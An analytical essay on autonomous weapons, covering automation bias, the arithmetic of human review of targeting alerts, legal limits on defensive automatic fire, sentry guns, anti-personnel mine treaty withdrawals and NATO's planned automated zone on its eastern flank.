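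In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited all 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey, in a median time of 12 minutes. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the nine-country study. The cadets were less prone to distorted judgement than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. The researchers had considered that cadets might be less prone to automation bias because of their training, or more prone, for instance because the army expects quick decisions.

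This evidence is encouraging but limited. Cadets differ from other young people in who applies and who gets in, as well as in their training, and the researchers say they can't prove that training made the difference. Nobody in the survey was tired, under fire or hundreds of alerts into a night shift. The Patriot crews were also fully trained, and part of their training was to trust the system.

Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better machine makes fewer mistakes, but its users become less likely to catch the ones that remain. Engineers therefore can't treat the machine's reliability and the human's as independent when estimating how reliable the two are together.

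One person can direct a large swarm of drones by giving it tasks, such as searching a block, and letting the machines divide up the work. But reviewing targets takes more time as the swarm grows. OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, worked towards swarms of up to 250 small drones and ground robots supporting infantry in cities. If each of 250 drones reported one possible target every ten minutes, and each report took 20 seconds to review, the resulting 25 reports a minute would occupy more than eight people full-time. A demonstration that one commander can direct a swarm is therefore little evidence that she could approve its strikes.

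### The workload in one border sector

The same calculation applies to a frontier. All the figures in the example below are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and they don't describe any real system.

Suppose software watches one sector and sends an alert whenever it thinks it has found a hostile vehicle. An officer needs 20 seconds, a third of a minute, to look at the image, compare it with a list of friendly vehicles and decide. The number of officers has to exceed the number of alerts per minute multiplied by the minutes each review takes:

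officers needed > alerts per minute × minutes per review

If each alert takes a third of a minute to review, 12 alerts a minute fully occupy four people (12 × ⅓ = 4). In practice the post needs more than four, because alerts arrive in bunches and people have to look away from the screen now and then. Each of the four would review three alerts a minute, or 1,440 in an eight-hour shift without a break. At 60 alerts a minute, the work would fully occupy 20 people (60 × ⅓ = 20).

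Suppose the post has only five supervisors when the 60 alerts a minute arrive. If they share the alerts equally, each supervisor gets 12 a minute, or one every five seconds. If they take 20 seconds over each alert, they clear 15 a minute, a quarter of the total, and the other 45 join a queue. After ten minutes 450 alerts are waiting, and the newest will reach a supervisor half an hour later, when the vehicle that triggered it could be 20 kilometres away. Neither choice gives every target a proper review.

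### Why the same alert means different things in peace and war

A full review also depends on how often the alerts are right, and the software's accuracy alone doesn't determine that. Suppose there are 10,000 movements in the sector. The software detects 99% of the hostile ones and raises a false alarm for 1% of the harmless ones. Ten of the movements are hostile on an ordinary day, compared with 5,000 during an attack.

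| | Ordinary day | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile movements | 10 | 5,000 |
| Harmless movements | 9,990 | 5,000 |
| Correct alerts (99% of the hostile) | 9.9 | 4,950 |
| False alerts (1% of the harmless) | 99.9 | 50 |
| All alerts | 109.8 | 5,000 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | About 9% | 99% |

The software is the same in both columns, and a manufacturer could truthfully call it 99% accurate in either case. But on the ordinary day ten out of eleven alerts are wrong, because there are so many harmless lorries, tractors and buses that the 1% flagged by mistake far outnumber the hostile vehicles.

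An officer has much more time to check each alert in peacetime than in war. About 110 peacetime alerts over 24 hours come to one every 13 minutes, so a single officer can call a patrol or send up a drone. If the 5,000 wartime alerts arrive at 60 a minute, they are over in 83 minutes. Her check is also less valuable in war, because the software is usually right then. This is the best argument for allowing more automation in war than in peace.

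But it has weaknesses. In the attack, 50 false alerts are mixed in with 4,950 correct ones. An officer who approves everything will be right 99% of the time, and that kind of experience teaches people to stop checking. On ordinary days, an officer who dismisses every alert is right 91% of the time, which encourages the opposite habit. That officer may dismiss the one alert that matters. The software also misses 50 hostile vehicles in the attack, and supervisors who look only at alerts won't see them. This form of automation bias is called an error of omission.

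Even in war, hostile objects may be a minority of what a sensor detects. The Defense Science Board gave the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles in Iraq as 4,000 to 1. With the border software's assumed error rates, nine missiles among 41,000 sorties would produce about nine correct alerts and 410 false ones, so about 2% of alerts would be correct. Although the Patriot crews were at war, the share of hostile objects in the sky was much closer to that of the table's ordinary day.

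A crew may also not know which situation it is in. Commanders had warned the Vincennes to expect an attack around the Fourth of July. In the month before, according to the US Department of Defense inquiry, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were airliners, so it was natural to expect another military aircraft. But more than 1,000 commercial flights a week used the Gulf's airspace, and ships challenged almost none of them. Airliners were therefore common in the area even though they were rare among the aircraft that ships challenged.

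### Each mode in peace and in an attack

Given the figures above, each mode of engagement fails in a different way. In the table below, the attack produces 60 alerts a minute, and five supervisors review as many as they can, taking 20 seconds per alert. The table also assumes, in the supervisors' favour, that every review is correct.

| Mode | Ordinary day | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | A false alert costs the officer time, and nothing fires unless she says so | 15 alerts a minute get an answer; the guns hold fire on the other 45, nearly all of them hostile |
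| Supervised | Each false alert leads to a strike unless the officer stops it; over a day she has about 100 to stop | The guns fire on the 45 that nobody reviews, hitting something harmless about every two minutes |
| Fully automatic | The guns strike about 100 harmless things and ten hostile ones | The guns strike about 50 harmless things and 4,950 hostile ones |

On an ordinary day, the officer has 13 minutes to spend on each alert, so the case for semi-automatic engagement is overwhelming. Supervised engagement might work while she is awake and the communications line is working, but with that much time there is little reason to accept the risk.

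In the attack, semi-automatic engagement protects people who stray into the sector but lets three-quarters of the detected attackers through without firing on them. Supervised engagement stops nearly all of the detected attackers, but reviewing a quarter of the alerts would catch only about 12 of the 50 false ones, so the guns would still hit about 38 harmless things. Singapore's objection about air defence, that people can't intervene in time, also applies here because there are so many vehicles, even though each one is slow.

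Even a good review may not be enough in peacetime. Suppose an officer with plenty of time rejects 90% of the false alerts and approves 95% of the correct ones. On the ordinary day she would approve about nine hostile targets and ten harmless ones, so roughly half of her approved strikes would be wrong even though a human had carefully considered each one. She would need a much better source of evidence, such as a patrol sent to look. Many peacetime alerts also shouldn't lead to a request to fire.

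### What the remedies cost

The most effective remedy in the example is to reduce the harmless movement in the strip. If the authorities fence it and close its roads, so that only 100 harmless movements a day remain among the ten hostile ones, the same software produces about ten correct alerts and one false one, and the share of correct alerts rises from 9% to 91%. This limit, set in advance, does more than any supervisor could. However, farmers lose their land, refugees lose an escape route, and the guns can't hit an enemy who goes around the strip.

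A narrower target profile works similarly. The RAF board wanted Patriot's criteria to reflect the missiles Iraq actually had, but this would make it harder for the software to recognise a weapon that intelligence had missed. Fogarty proposed telling Iran that American forces would presume an aircraft crossing the Gulf harmless only if it flew above 25,000 feet. This would have given captains a clear rule, but Flight 655 had been assigned 14,000 feet for a short flight, and a pilot who never received the notice would have been in more danger. Crist rejected the proposal because the international civil aviation body was already dealing with the relevant points.

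Caps on the number of engagements are harder to set. A limit of five shots before an officer must reauthorise the weapon, as at one of the border posts described earlier, makes sense on a quiet night. If it covered the whole sector during the attack, the guns could use it up in five seconds, and the officer would have to renew it 12 times a minute, which she would soon do without thinking. Raising the cap to 300 would give her five minutes between decisions but allow about three wrong strikes in each interval. Commanders could set different caps for peace and war, as long as someone decides beforehand what would justify switching between them.

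Grouping targets reduces the number of decisions. If the software bundles the 60 alerts into five groups of 12, each supervisor has one group a minute. She still has five seconds per vehicle if she examines each one, so grouping saves time only when one judgement covers them all, as with tanks that a drone has kept in view. If the alerts are just close together, a group of 12 has about an 11% chance of containing at least one false alert, assuming the errors are independent. The errors may not be independent, because software that mistakes one yellow bus for a troop carrier will probably mistake every bus in the convoy.

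Another way to sort alerts is to send people only those the software classifies with low confidence. If these were one in ten, two officers could review the six that arrived each minute, and a third officer would give them some slack. This uses human attention well when the software's confidence is low in the cases it gets wrong. It would not have helped the Tornado, which met every criterion for a missile.

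Slower defaults leave time for new evidence to arrive. The clearest support for them in the official inquiries is the RAF board's finding that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado. A designer could make the guns wait 30 seconds, and hold fire if the officer doesn't answer, unless the target has come within a set distance. In that time an armoured carrier doing 40 kilometres an hour covers about 330 metres, which a defender can usually accept, but a missile at 300 metres a second covers nine kilometres. Against missiles, this default would often mean taking the hit, and a battery that loses its radar can't protect anyone else. A delay also doesn't reduce the number of alerts, so an officer receiving 60 a minute would still face a queue.

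Better displays seem the easiest improvement. After the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens, and Crowe wanted commanders to have a way to separate crucial information from the rest. The border officer's display might show the raw image next to the label, along with the reasons against a strike. But someone still has to decide in advance what counts as crucial, and a tired officer is less likely to notice whatever the designers leave out.

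Training has the most direct experimental support of any remedy, though the West Point result can't show which part of the cadets' education helped, if any did. Kahn and colleagues note that by October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias, and that the Geneva draft of May 2025 called for measures against that bias. The inquiries suggest what to practise. The RAF board criticised Patriot training for neglecting false alarms, and Fogarty proposed that some target drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, close to the simulated attackers.

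A border unit could do something similar by mixing false alerts into the real ones and recording how often officers catch them. This would also show commanders whether their officers' approvals are real decisions. Planting false alerts takes time from other training and adds to the workload, and officers who expect them may hesitate over a real attack. Training can improve a 20-second review and perhaps shorten it to 15 seconds, but at 60 alerts a minute, the shorter reviews would still occupy 15 people.

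## Whether defensive use justifies looser control

The campaigners who first demanded meaningful human control did not ask navies to scrap guns that shoot down missiles automatically. Singapore also used air defence as its example when it objected in Geneva to constant human control. If automatic fire is acceptable in air defence, a government guarding a long frontier may ask why its guns, which are also defensive, should need an officer's permission to fire.

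The case for automatic interception rests on four premises:

- An incoming missile is recognisable, because almost nothing harmless moves at that speed and on that course.
- It arrives too fast for a person to choose whether to fire.
- If nobody fires, it will probably kill people.
- It is not a person and has nobody aboard.

The argument shows, fairly convincingly, that a gun may fire at missiles automatically within limits that people have set. But none of its premises depends on who is defending. It applies equally to an invading warship under missile attack, and it doesn't justify the invaded country's use of a gun that fires automatically at lorries. The argument justifies interception, and anyone who wants to extend it to another target or place has to check the premises again.

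### From a ship to a base to a border

At sea, few harmless objects come near a warship, and the missile is heading for the ship itself. Even there, the premises depend on each other more than they seem to. A missile has nobody aboard, but software may mistake a crewed aircraft for one. The Patriot batteries that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 were defending against missiles. Three people died because the first premise was false, which made the fourth false as well.

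A base on land also faces rockets and mortar shells, which guns such as Germany's MANTIS are meant to shoot down. A shell in flight is at least as easy to recognise as a missile. But people live nearby, the base's own helicopters come and go, and whatever the guns fire falls back to the ground. Because the base stays in one place, its commander can learn what surrounds it, close the airspace overhead and mark sectors the guns may not fire into.

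A border lacks most of these advantages. It may run for hundreds of kilometres past villages, roads and flight paths, and no authority can keep that whole area clear for months. A drone that crosses at night may be carrying explosives to a barracks or smuggling cigarettes. An object that crosses a border may not yet threaten anyone, unlike a missile on course for a ship, which directly threatens the crew.

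A state can avoid part of this difficulty by defending particular places along the frontier instead of the line itself. A gun that guards a staffed radar station and fires only at drones diving towards the station is used in nearly the same way as a gun on a ship.

### From missiles to vehicles to people

The premises are also weaker for other kinds of target. The table below shows how long each object takes to cover six kilometres at an assumed speed.

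| Approaching object | Can a sensor recognise it? | Time for 6 km | Danger if nobody fires | People aboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 300 metres a second | Usually | 20 seconds | Immediate | None |
| Drone at 180 km/h | Often, but smugglers and farmers fly drones too | 2 minutes | Depends on its load and course | None |
| Tank at 40 km/h | Usually, in open country | 9 minutes | Depends on what the crew does | A crew |
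| Lorry at 60 km/h | Poorly, since armies and farms use similar ones | 6 minutes | Unknown | One person or dozens |
| Person walking at 5 km/h | As a person, but not as a lawful target | 72 minutes | Unknown | The target is a person |

Nine minutes is long enough for an officer to check the tank through a second sensor and ask whether any friendly armour is late returning. A mass attack can bring the time pressure back, as it did in the border sector with 60 alerts a minute. But that pressure depends on how many vehicles each officer has to assess, so a government can reduce it by adding officers. Extra staff can't lengthen the time available to respond to a missile, which depends on the missile's speed.

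Target recognition works much better for tanks than for lorries. According to the ICRC, activating an autonomous weapon against a type of troop carrier is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

British forces had a similar problem with Brimstone, an anti-armour missile that originally worked only in an autonomous mode. It searched for vehicles inside a "kill box" that its operator had marked and selected which to hit. This didn't fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version with laser guidance, which let a person select the target.

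The fourth premise is also false for crewed vehicles. Unlike a missile, a tank has a crew who may retreat or surrender, and the tank itself may break down. The law of war doesn't oblige defenders to wait for this while the crew is fighting, but it does oblige them to stop attacking once the crew has surrendered. An intact tank may look the same to a heat sensor before and after its crew decides to surrender.

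The argument that defensive use justifies looser control is very weak when the targets are people on foot, because their protection from attack can depend on their motive, which a camera can't detect. In one ICRC example, which could easily arise at a guarded fence, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses that protection while doing so.

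Surrender is also hard to recognise. States disagree even about the white flag. Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. The law forbids denying quarter, which means fighting so that there are no survivors, even against enemy soldiers. The ICRC says that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury, especially in swarms, may amount to denying quarter.

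### What Article 49 leaves unchanged

The law does not set a lower standard for defenders that might make these problems matter less. Under Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, violence against an enemy counts as an attack even when used in defence. A border gun that fires at an invader must therefore meet the same three rules as the invader's gun, even though the invader has no right to be there. The rules on when a state may use force are separate from the rules on how it must fight, so complying with the first does not exempt a state from the second.

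The Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an “Attack” under the Law of Armed Conflict* warns against relying on Article 49 alone to define "attack", because this would ignore the word's meaning in Geneva Law, the branch that protects persons and objects.

The ICRC treats each occasion on which an autonomous weapon selects and strikes something as a separate attack. Twelve vehicles struck one after another overnight by the same gun count as twelve attacks. For proportionality, some governments want to measure the military advantage of an attack "as a whole", but the ICRC accepts this only where several strikes form part of one finite, connected operation, such as destroying an air-defence system. On this view, a defender would have to justify the harm from a shot by the advantage gained from that shot, or from the limited operation it belongs to, rather than by the value of holding the frontier.

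The law already makes some allowance for speed. Attackers need only take precautions that are feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances, and very little is feasible in the last twenty seconds of a missile's flight. But in the ICRC's view, users can't use their own weapon's speed as an excuse. If another feasible weapon would have left time to warn civilians or stop the strike, the rules may require them to use it.

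A ship's crew usually has no slower weapon that will stop a missile at close range. A brigade facing tanks has anti-tank teams, artillery and guns that fire only on order, so it has to explain why those would not be enough. It may be able to if the attack is large enough or the enemy has already killed the gunners.

### Strict control by default

In a working paper for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) gave up looking for one standard of control for every weapon. They worried that a standard strict enough for weapons that search for targets in a town would be too strict for missile defences, where looser control may be enough.

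They have since developed this into a rule. By default, a person must select every target, either independently or from several that the software suggests. States may agree internationally on exceptions, written as if-then rules. The "if" part covers what the weapon does, what it is used against, where it operates, and how it works, including whether it loiters, swarms or relies on machine learning. The "then" part sets how much human control is enough.

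In their main example, a weapon that only defends against objects and operates in sufficiently predictable surroundings may select and engage targets under a supervisor who can override it. They are stricter about weapons aimed at people or occupied vehicles. A person would have to approve each target, even on the high seas or in a desert without civilians, to check whether anyone there is wounded or surrendering. They reject fully automatic fire unless the area and time are so narrow that a person has in effect made the choice.

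A frontier force would find this rule hard to meet. The supervised gun at the hypothetical border post, which fires at armoured vehicles in an empty strip unless an officer stops it, would break the rule because armoured vehicles usually have crews. The other hypothetical post, where an officer approves one proposal a minute, would comply only if states had agreed on an exception and its 40 kilometres were free of civilians. Yet the officer with the stop button better understood what her weapons could do. The rule is clearer about who makes the choice than about how much that person must know, although Amoroso and Tamburrini also want displays that explain why the machine acts as it does and training in its limits.

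The default is still attractive because a government that wants looser control would have to state its premises and persuade others, and couldn't simply call a weapon defensive. Agreement would be hard to get, since in a forum that works by consensus a rival could refuse to list another country's guns. No navy would leave Phalanx switched off while diplomats argued, so the familiar missile defences would probably have to be on the list from the start.

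I expect the word "defensive" to cause the most trouble later, because governments usually describe their weapons that way, and a gun installed to guard a border can be mounted on a truck and used to attack.

 A list that named objects and places would be harder to stretch.

### Limits on what a machine may target

The ICRC's proposals would apply equally to defensive and offensive weapons. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC asked states to add two provisions to the Geneva text. One would prohibit developing and using autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or that have a target profile representing people. The other would limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

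Under existing law, an object can also become a military objective through its location, purpose or use. A hill may qualify because of where it is, a bridge because enemy forces are about to cross it, and a hotel because troops are sleeping there. These objects can lose that status quickly. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but is carrying only civilians again when the weapon strikes it. A tank is military by nature, so a judgement made about it six hours ago is much more likely to hold.

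The ICRC would let a supervised weapon fire at a crewed tank if its other limits on time, area and the presence of civilians were met, but Amoroso and Tamburrini would not. The ICRC's rule is easier to apply, because a sensor can distinguish a tank from a person more reliably than an empty vehicle from an occupied one. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule gives more weight to the lives of the people inside. If the objection to autonomous weapons is that machines shouldn't decide who dies, it seems to apply to a tank's crew as much as to people in the open.

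Other participants in the talks also wanted a ban on targeting people. Some asked for one at a consultation in January 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Governments that resisted new limits, including Russia and the United States, relied mainly on existing law.

Their position has some merit as an objection to the limit to military objectives by nature. An invading army also travels in ordinary lorries, and a lorry full of enemy soldiers is a lawful target. The limit would therefore forbid autonomous weapons from some strikes that a human gunner could lawfully make. Supporters of the limit can answer that the gunner remains free to fire, so the defender loses only automatic fire, and only against the vehicles that sensors confuse most easily. This is a good answer when attacks are light, but a weaker one when a brigade has too few gunners.

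The American argument that autonomy can make strikes more accurate is weaker when the targets are people, because a gun may accurately hit the person its software selected while that person is trying to surrender. The Pentagon's 2023 directive also treats people and materiel differently, since its exemptions for supervised defensive weapons cover only engagements against materiel. But the United States opposes new international prohibitions, perhaps partly because a government can change its own policy whenever it likes.

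### Guns that guard a line

A sentry gun stays in place for months or years, and the longer it is active, the more its surroundings can change. Farmers may come to harvest the fields, refugees may find a new route, and soldiers from the other side may cross to defect. In peacetime, a gun that fires automatically at anyone who crosses the frontier would also be very hard to reconcile with human rights law.

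The best-known example is the SGR-A1, which Samsung Techwin developed for the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas. IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin’s latest* describes its low-light and thermal cameras, laser rangefinder, acoustic device and machine gun, which can fire real or rubber bullets. It also quotes sales literature that calls the SGR-A1 a "remote controlled system". Few dispute that the machine can detect intruders automatically and that a person can fire the gun.

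Whether the Samsung robot can also fire by itself is disputed. Lawfare infers that it must be able to decide to shoot, because the Samsung team's leader, Myung Ho Yoo, said in 2007 that this decision "should be made by a human, not the robot". The inference is weak, because people also say this about machines that cannot make the decision.

Better evidence comes from a report that California Polytechnic State University wrote for the US Office of Naval Research, which says the gun has an autonomous function. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and several large news organisations have said the same, though their agreement adds little evidence if they all relied on the same early descriptions. Samsung Techwin denied it. In 2010 its spokesman said that the robots could watch automatically but "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". The claim that the gun has an autonomous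 mode is therefore well supported but disputed by the manufacturer, and none of these accounts describes the gun using such a mode in service.

The Super aEgis II is a heavier South Korean gun made by DoDAAM. One of the company's engineers told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically, and that customers had asked for safeguards because they feared a mistake. After that, operators had to enter a password before the gun could fire. Amoroso and Tamburrini place the gun in the demilitarized zone and say only that it can reportedly operate fully automatically. They use it as an example of a weapon in predictable surroundings because no civilians are there. Defectors who cross the zone complicate that description, but Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule would still require a person to approve each shot.

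Israel has had remotely operated machine guns along the Gaza fence since about 2008. Press accounts describe soldiers in a control room who watch the cameras and fire after a commander approves. Defense News reported in 2007 that the army hoped to eventually remove the person from the sequence, but that plan predates the guns' entry into service and is not evidence of how they work now.

In all three cases, the public evidence for automatic fire at people concerns capabilities and intentions, and doesn't establish that any of these armies has relied on it. DoDAAM's customers demanded a password, which suggests that at least some buyers didn't want to rely on automatic fire.

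### Mines as the oldest case

Long before they had computers, armies guarded frontiers with weapons that nobody controlled after activation. The ICRC describes mines set off by contact or by a victim as rudimentary autonomous weapons. In a mine with a pressure plate, the plate is the sensor and a certain weight is the target profile.

States began restricting such weapons at sea. The Hague Convention of 1907 banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of the person who laid them losing control of them, and anchored mines unless they became harmless as soon as they broke loose. The one-hour limit shows that diplomats were already dealing with loss of control over a weapon that selects its own target.

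On land, states agreed a first protocol on mines under the CCW in 1980, but it proved insufficient and they tightened it in 1996. Amended Protocol II requires measures such as fencing and monitoring to keep civilians away from mines, and it limits how long some mines may stay active. At least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still function after 120 days.

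After trying limits on time and place, most states decided that these were not enough for mines that target people. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. It doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines or mines that a soldier detonates by command. The convention is therefore a precedent for the distinction between people and objects that the ICRC wants for autonomous weapons.

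The precedent is imperfect because many mine victims are civilians who step on a mine years after a war, whereas a sentry gun stops working when its power or ammunition runs out. But an active sentry gun that fires at any human shape poses the same problem as a mine, because neither can tell a soldier from a refugee.

### Why five frontier states left the Ottawa Convention

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland gave notice that they were leaving the convention. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, according to MAG, a mine-clearance charity. Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* (2026) reports that Finland's took effect on 10 January 2026. MAG expected Poland's to take effect on 20 February.

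In a joint announcement on 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states argued that the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that they had to consider every measure to strengthen deterrence and defence, according to Baltic Sentinel's *Baltic States and Poland Withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on Anti-Personnel Mines*. Russia has never joined the treaty and has the world's largest stockpile of anti-personnel mines.

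The war in Ukraine provided the military argument. Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, describe how Ukrainian forces retook more than 6,000 square kilometres in 2022, before Russia built the Surovikin Line, a layered defence over 800 kilometres long. Its dense minefields played a significant part in blunting Ukraine's offensive the following year. Mines slow an attacker and push vehicles and soldiers towards places where artillery and drones can hit them. They also frighten people who know they are there. The line combined mines with trenches, obstacles and other defences, so it doesn't show how much the anti-personnel mines contributed by themselves.

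The five states withdrew while at peace because a withdrawal takes six months, and a state that is at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine was already at war, so withdrawing would not have released it. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead, on the grounds that nobody could have foreseen the circumstances when it joined. Delval and Rogers find that argument difficult to sustain, because the convention exists to restrain the use of mines in war.

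Despite their withdrawals, the five states are still bound by the general law of armed conflict and by Amended Protocol II. The plans for the Baltic Defence Line, a belt of obstacles and fortifications up to 50 kilometres deep, provide for laying anti-personnel mines only once hostilities have begun. This greatly reduces the danger to civilians in peacetime, but it gives the defenders less time to fence and mark the minefields.

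Critics, including the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, fear that the decision will harm civilians. The argument for it is also quite different from the argument for missile interception. A person walking into a minefield is easy to tell from a missile, does not arrive within seconds and may threaten nobody. The five governments based their case on the overall danger of invasion. That danger is serious, but it cannot by itself justify a weapon, since it would justify chemical weapons just as well. The governments still need to show that anti-personnel mines would achieve something that neither supervised weapons nor the anti-vehicle mines they were always allowed to use would achieve.

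The exits from the Ottawa Convention are also a warning about withdrawal clauses for anyone drafting a treaty on autonomous weapons. Under the convention, a state's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is at war, which gives a state that fears war a reason to leave beforehand.

### How far a sensor network resembles a minefield

A network of cameras, software and guns along a frontier has much in common with a minefield. People install both in advance without knowing who the target will be, and the target's arrival triggers the strike. Both can deter attackers or steer them towards another route. According to the GGE on LAWS, the Geneva draft of December 2025 treated an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components, so a camera on one hill and a gun on another could form a single weapon.

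A diplomatic draft from July 2024 expressly excluded mines. The organisation Article 36 replied in *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) that mines do fit the general description, but accepted that other treaties already regulate them.

The main differences between the network and a minefield favour the network. Its operators can switch it off if a bus breaks down in the strip, narrow its target profile overnight and keep a record of each shot. A minefield can't distinguish a tank from a heavy tractor, and clearing it may take years. If a government would otherwise lay anti-personnel mines, a supervised network that fires only at armoured vehicles could well be more humane.

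A mine injures people close to it, so a fence and signs can mark the danger. A networked gun may reach several kilometres, and people within range cannot see where it is permitted to fire. It can fire repeatedly, and one bad software update can introduce the same error at every post. An enemy can also hack or deceive it, which is difficult to do to a pressure plate. Operators can set limits on the network in many more ways than on a mine, but the network is more dangerous if those limits fail.

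The Ottawa Convention's treatment of command-detonated mines is the closest comparison to the modes of engagement. The convention allows a charge that a soldier watching the road detonates when enemy troops arrive, but it bans the same charge fitted with a tripwire. A network that waits for an officer to select a person is like the first device, and one that fires at any person who appears is like the second. The convention covers explosive munitions, not guns, so a state could remain a party and still build an automatic gun that does much the same job as a banned mine.

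The ICRC's proposed ban would close that gap, since its wording on the presence, proximity or contact of a person closely follows the Ottawa Convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine. This will make the five states that have just left the convention less likely to accept the ban. Unless a new treaty excluded mines, as the 2024 draft did, joining it could mean once again giving up the weapon they left the convention to regain.

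## NATO's plan for an automated zone on its eastern flank

Planners of NATO's Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative (EFDI) want to link sensors, drones, robots and missiles from northern Finland to the Black Sea, so that a Russian attack would meet machines before it reached soldiers. The first phase is due to include Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, the five states that left the Ottawa Convention, along with Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria, according to myportal.gr's *Το ΝΑΤΟ χτίζει αντι-drone τείχος από τη Φινλανδία μέχρι τη Μαύρη Θάλασσα*, a Greek summary of a Defense News report.

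Much of the explanation of the plan has come from American officers, because General Christopher Donahue commanded both NATO's Allied Land Command and US Army Europe and Africa when their staffs developed it. These officers and their NATO colleagues have described the role of humans in the plan differently.

### From a wargame to a border zone

Lieutenant Colonel Sam Rosenberg, the American planner who led the work, explained the reasoning in a July 2026 interview (Manea, 2026, *Interview with Sam Rosenberg*). He thinks Russia could, within about two years of the fighting in Ukraine ending, mass troops quickly, seize a piece of NATO territory and use nuclear threats to keep it. NATO used to rely mainly on threatening to punish such an attack. The war in Ukraine convinced planners that the losses involved in retaking ground are too heavy, so they now want to stop an attacker from taking any,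 which strategists call deterrence by denial.

The staff held a wargame in April 2025. They first worked out how to destroy the Russian air defences and missiles that would keep NATO reinforcements away. Around May, Donahue asked them to add a defence in depth using uncrewed systems.

Donahue announced the plan, then called the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line, at a conference in Wiesbaden on 16 July 2025. According to U.S. Army Europe and Africa's *Transcript* (2025), work had started in the Baltics. He claimed that NATO could now take down the defences of Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave about 47 miles wide, from the ground and faster than ever before. He asked companies for a common launcher that could fire any ally's munitions, in attack or defence, and wanted everything to be "optionally manned". He did not say who would decide to fire, and that can't be inferred from the lack of a crew on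 the launcher.

Rosenberg also rejects the view that the EFDI is simply defensive. He says much of its deterrent value comes from keeping NATO's soldiers able to manoeuvre and threaten something Russia values. A government that justified looser control over these weapons by saying they only guard a border would therefore be leaving out part of the plan.

### The parts of the network

Brigadier General Thomas Lowin, a German officer at Allied Land Command, described the zone to the newspaper Welt am Sonntag in January 2026. According to AFP's *NATO wants 'automated' defences along borders with Russia* (2026), an attacker would have to cross an "automated zone" before reaching "a sort of hot zone", where traditional combat could happen. Sensors on the ground, in the air, in space and in cyberspace would detect enemy forces and activate the defences. These would include drones, semi-autonomous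 combat vehicles, ground robots and automatic air and missile defences.

Rosenberg divides the zone into three layers. In the detection layer, cameras, heat sensors and microphones along the border would detect a column, and long-endurance drones would track it. In the disruption layer, cheap attack drones would hit it. In the third layer, artillery, long-range missiles and munitions fired from containers would destroy what was left. He wants to wear down Russia's initial advantage in numbers until NATO troops can manoeuvre against the remaining forces.

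A "data backbone" would connect all this. Each country would store its data in its own cloud but could send information about a threat it detected to another country, which could then attack the target. The software has to join systems that the allies bought separately and that often can't exchange data. Stanciuc (2026), in *NATO's AI 'Kill Web' on its eastern flank*, describes the older method, in which a drone flagged a target to headquarters, analysts checked it, and a firing order went back down the chain. In a "kill web", data can go to whichever weapon or operator is best placed to use it. This saves time partly because radio messages spend less time in transit and partly because people spend less time checking.

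Lowin also expects larger stockpiles in the border states. Bondarieva and Tyshchenko report in *NATO plans unmanned robotic zone on border with Russia and Belarus* that these would include depots for rearming the automated zone as well as for equipping troops. The standing forces remain, partly because uncrewed ground systems still aren't very good at capturing territory. NATO has nine battlegroups on the flank, all within its command structure, and Rosenberg describes the EFDI as a supplement to the existing defence plans.

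The most detailed public list of equipment comes from *Engineering and Constructing NATO's Technology-Forward Eastern Flank Deterrence Line* (Sawser, 2026), an American colonel's briefing for engineers in March 2026. The colonel showed an "autonomous zone" roughly 30 kilometres deep, ahead of NATO's own front line. His requirements included ground robots for use against tanks and against people, machines that lay minefields by themselves, and munitions stored in containers. The targets already assigned on one slide are all equipment, such as tanks, artillery and command posts. The anti-personnel robots matter more for the Geneva talks, because the ICRC's proposed ban would cover them if they chose their own targets, but not if an operator aimed them.

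Another of Sawser's slides shows a template for an obstacle belt with a 10-kilometre frontage. The template includes 20 "autonomous firing positions", 20 positions for launching drones, and a buffer zone with international monitors. NATO's border with Russia has no such buffer zone, so the template is not a plan of any existing stretch of that border.

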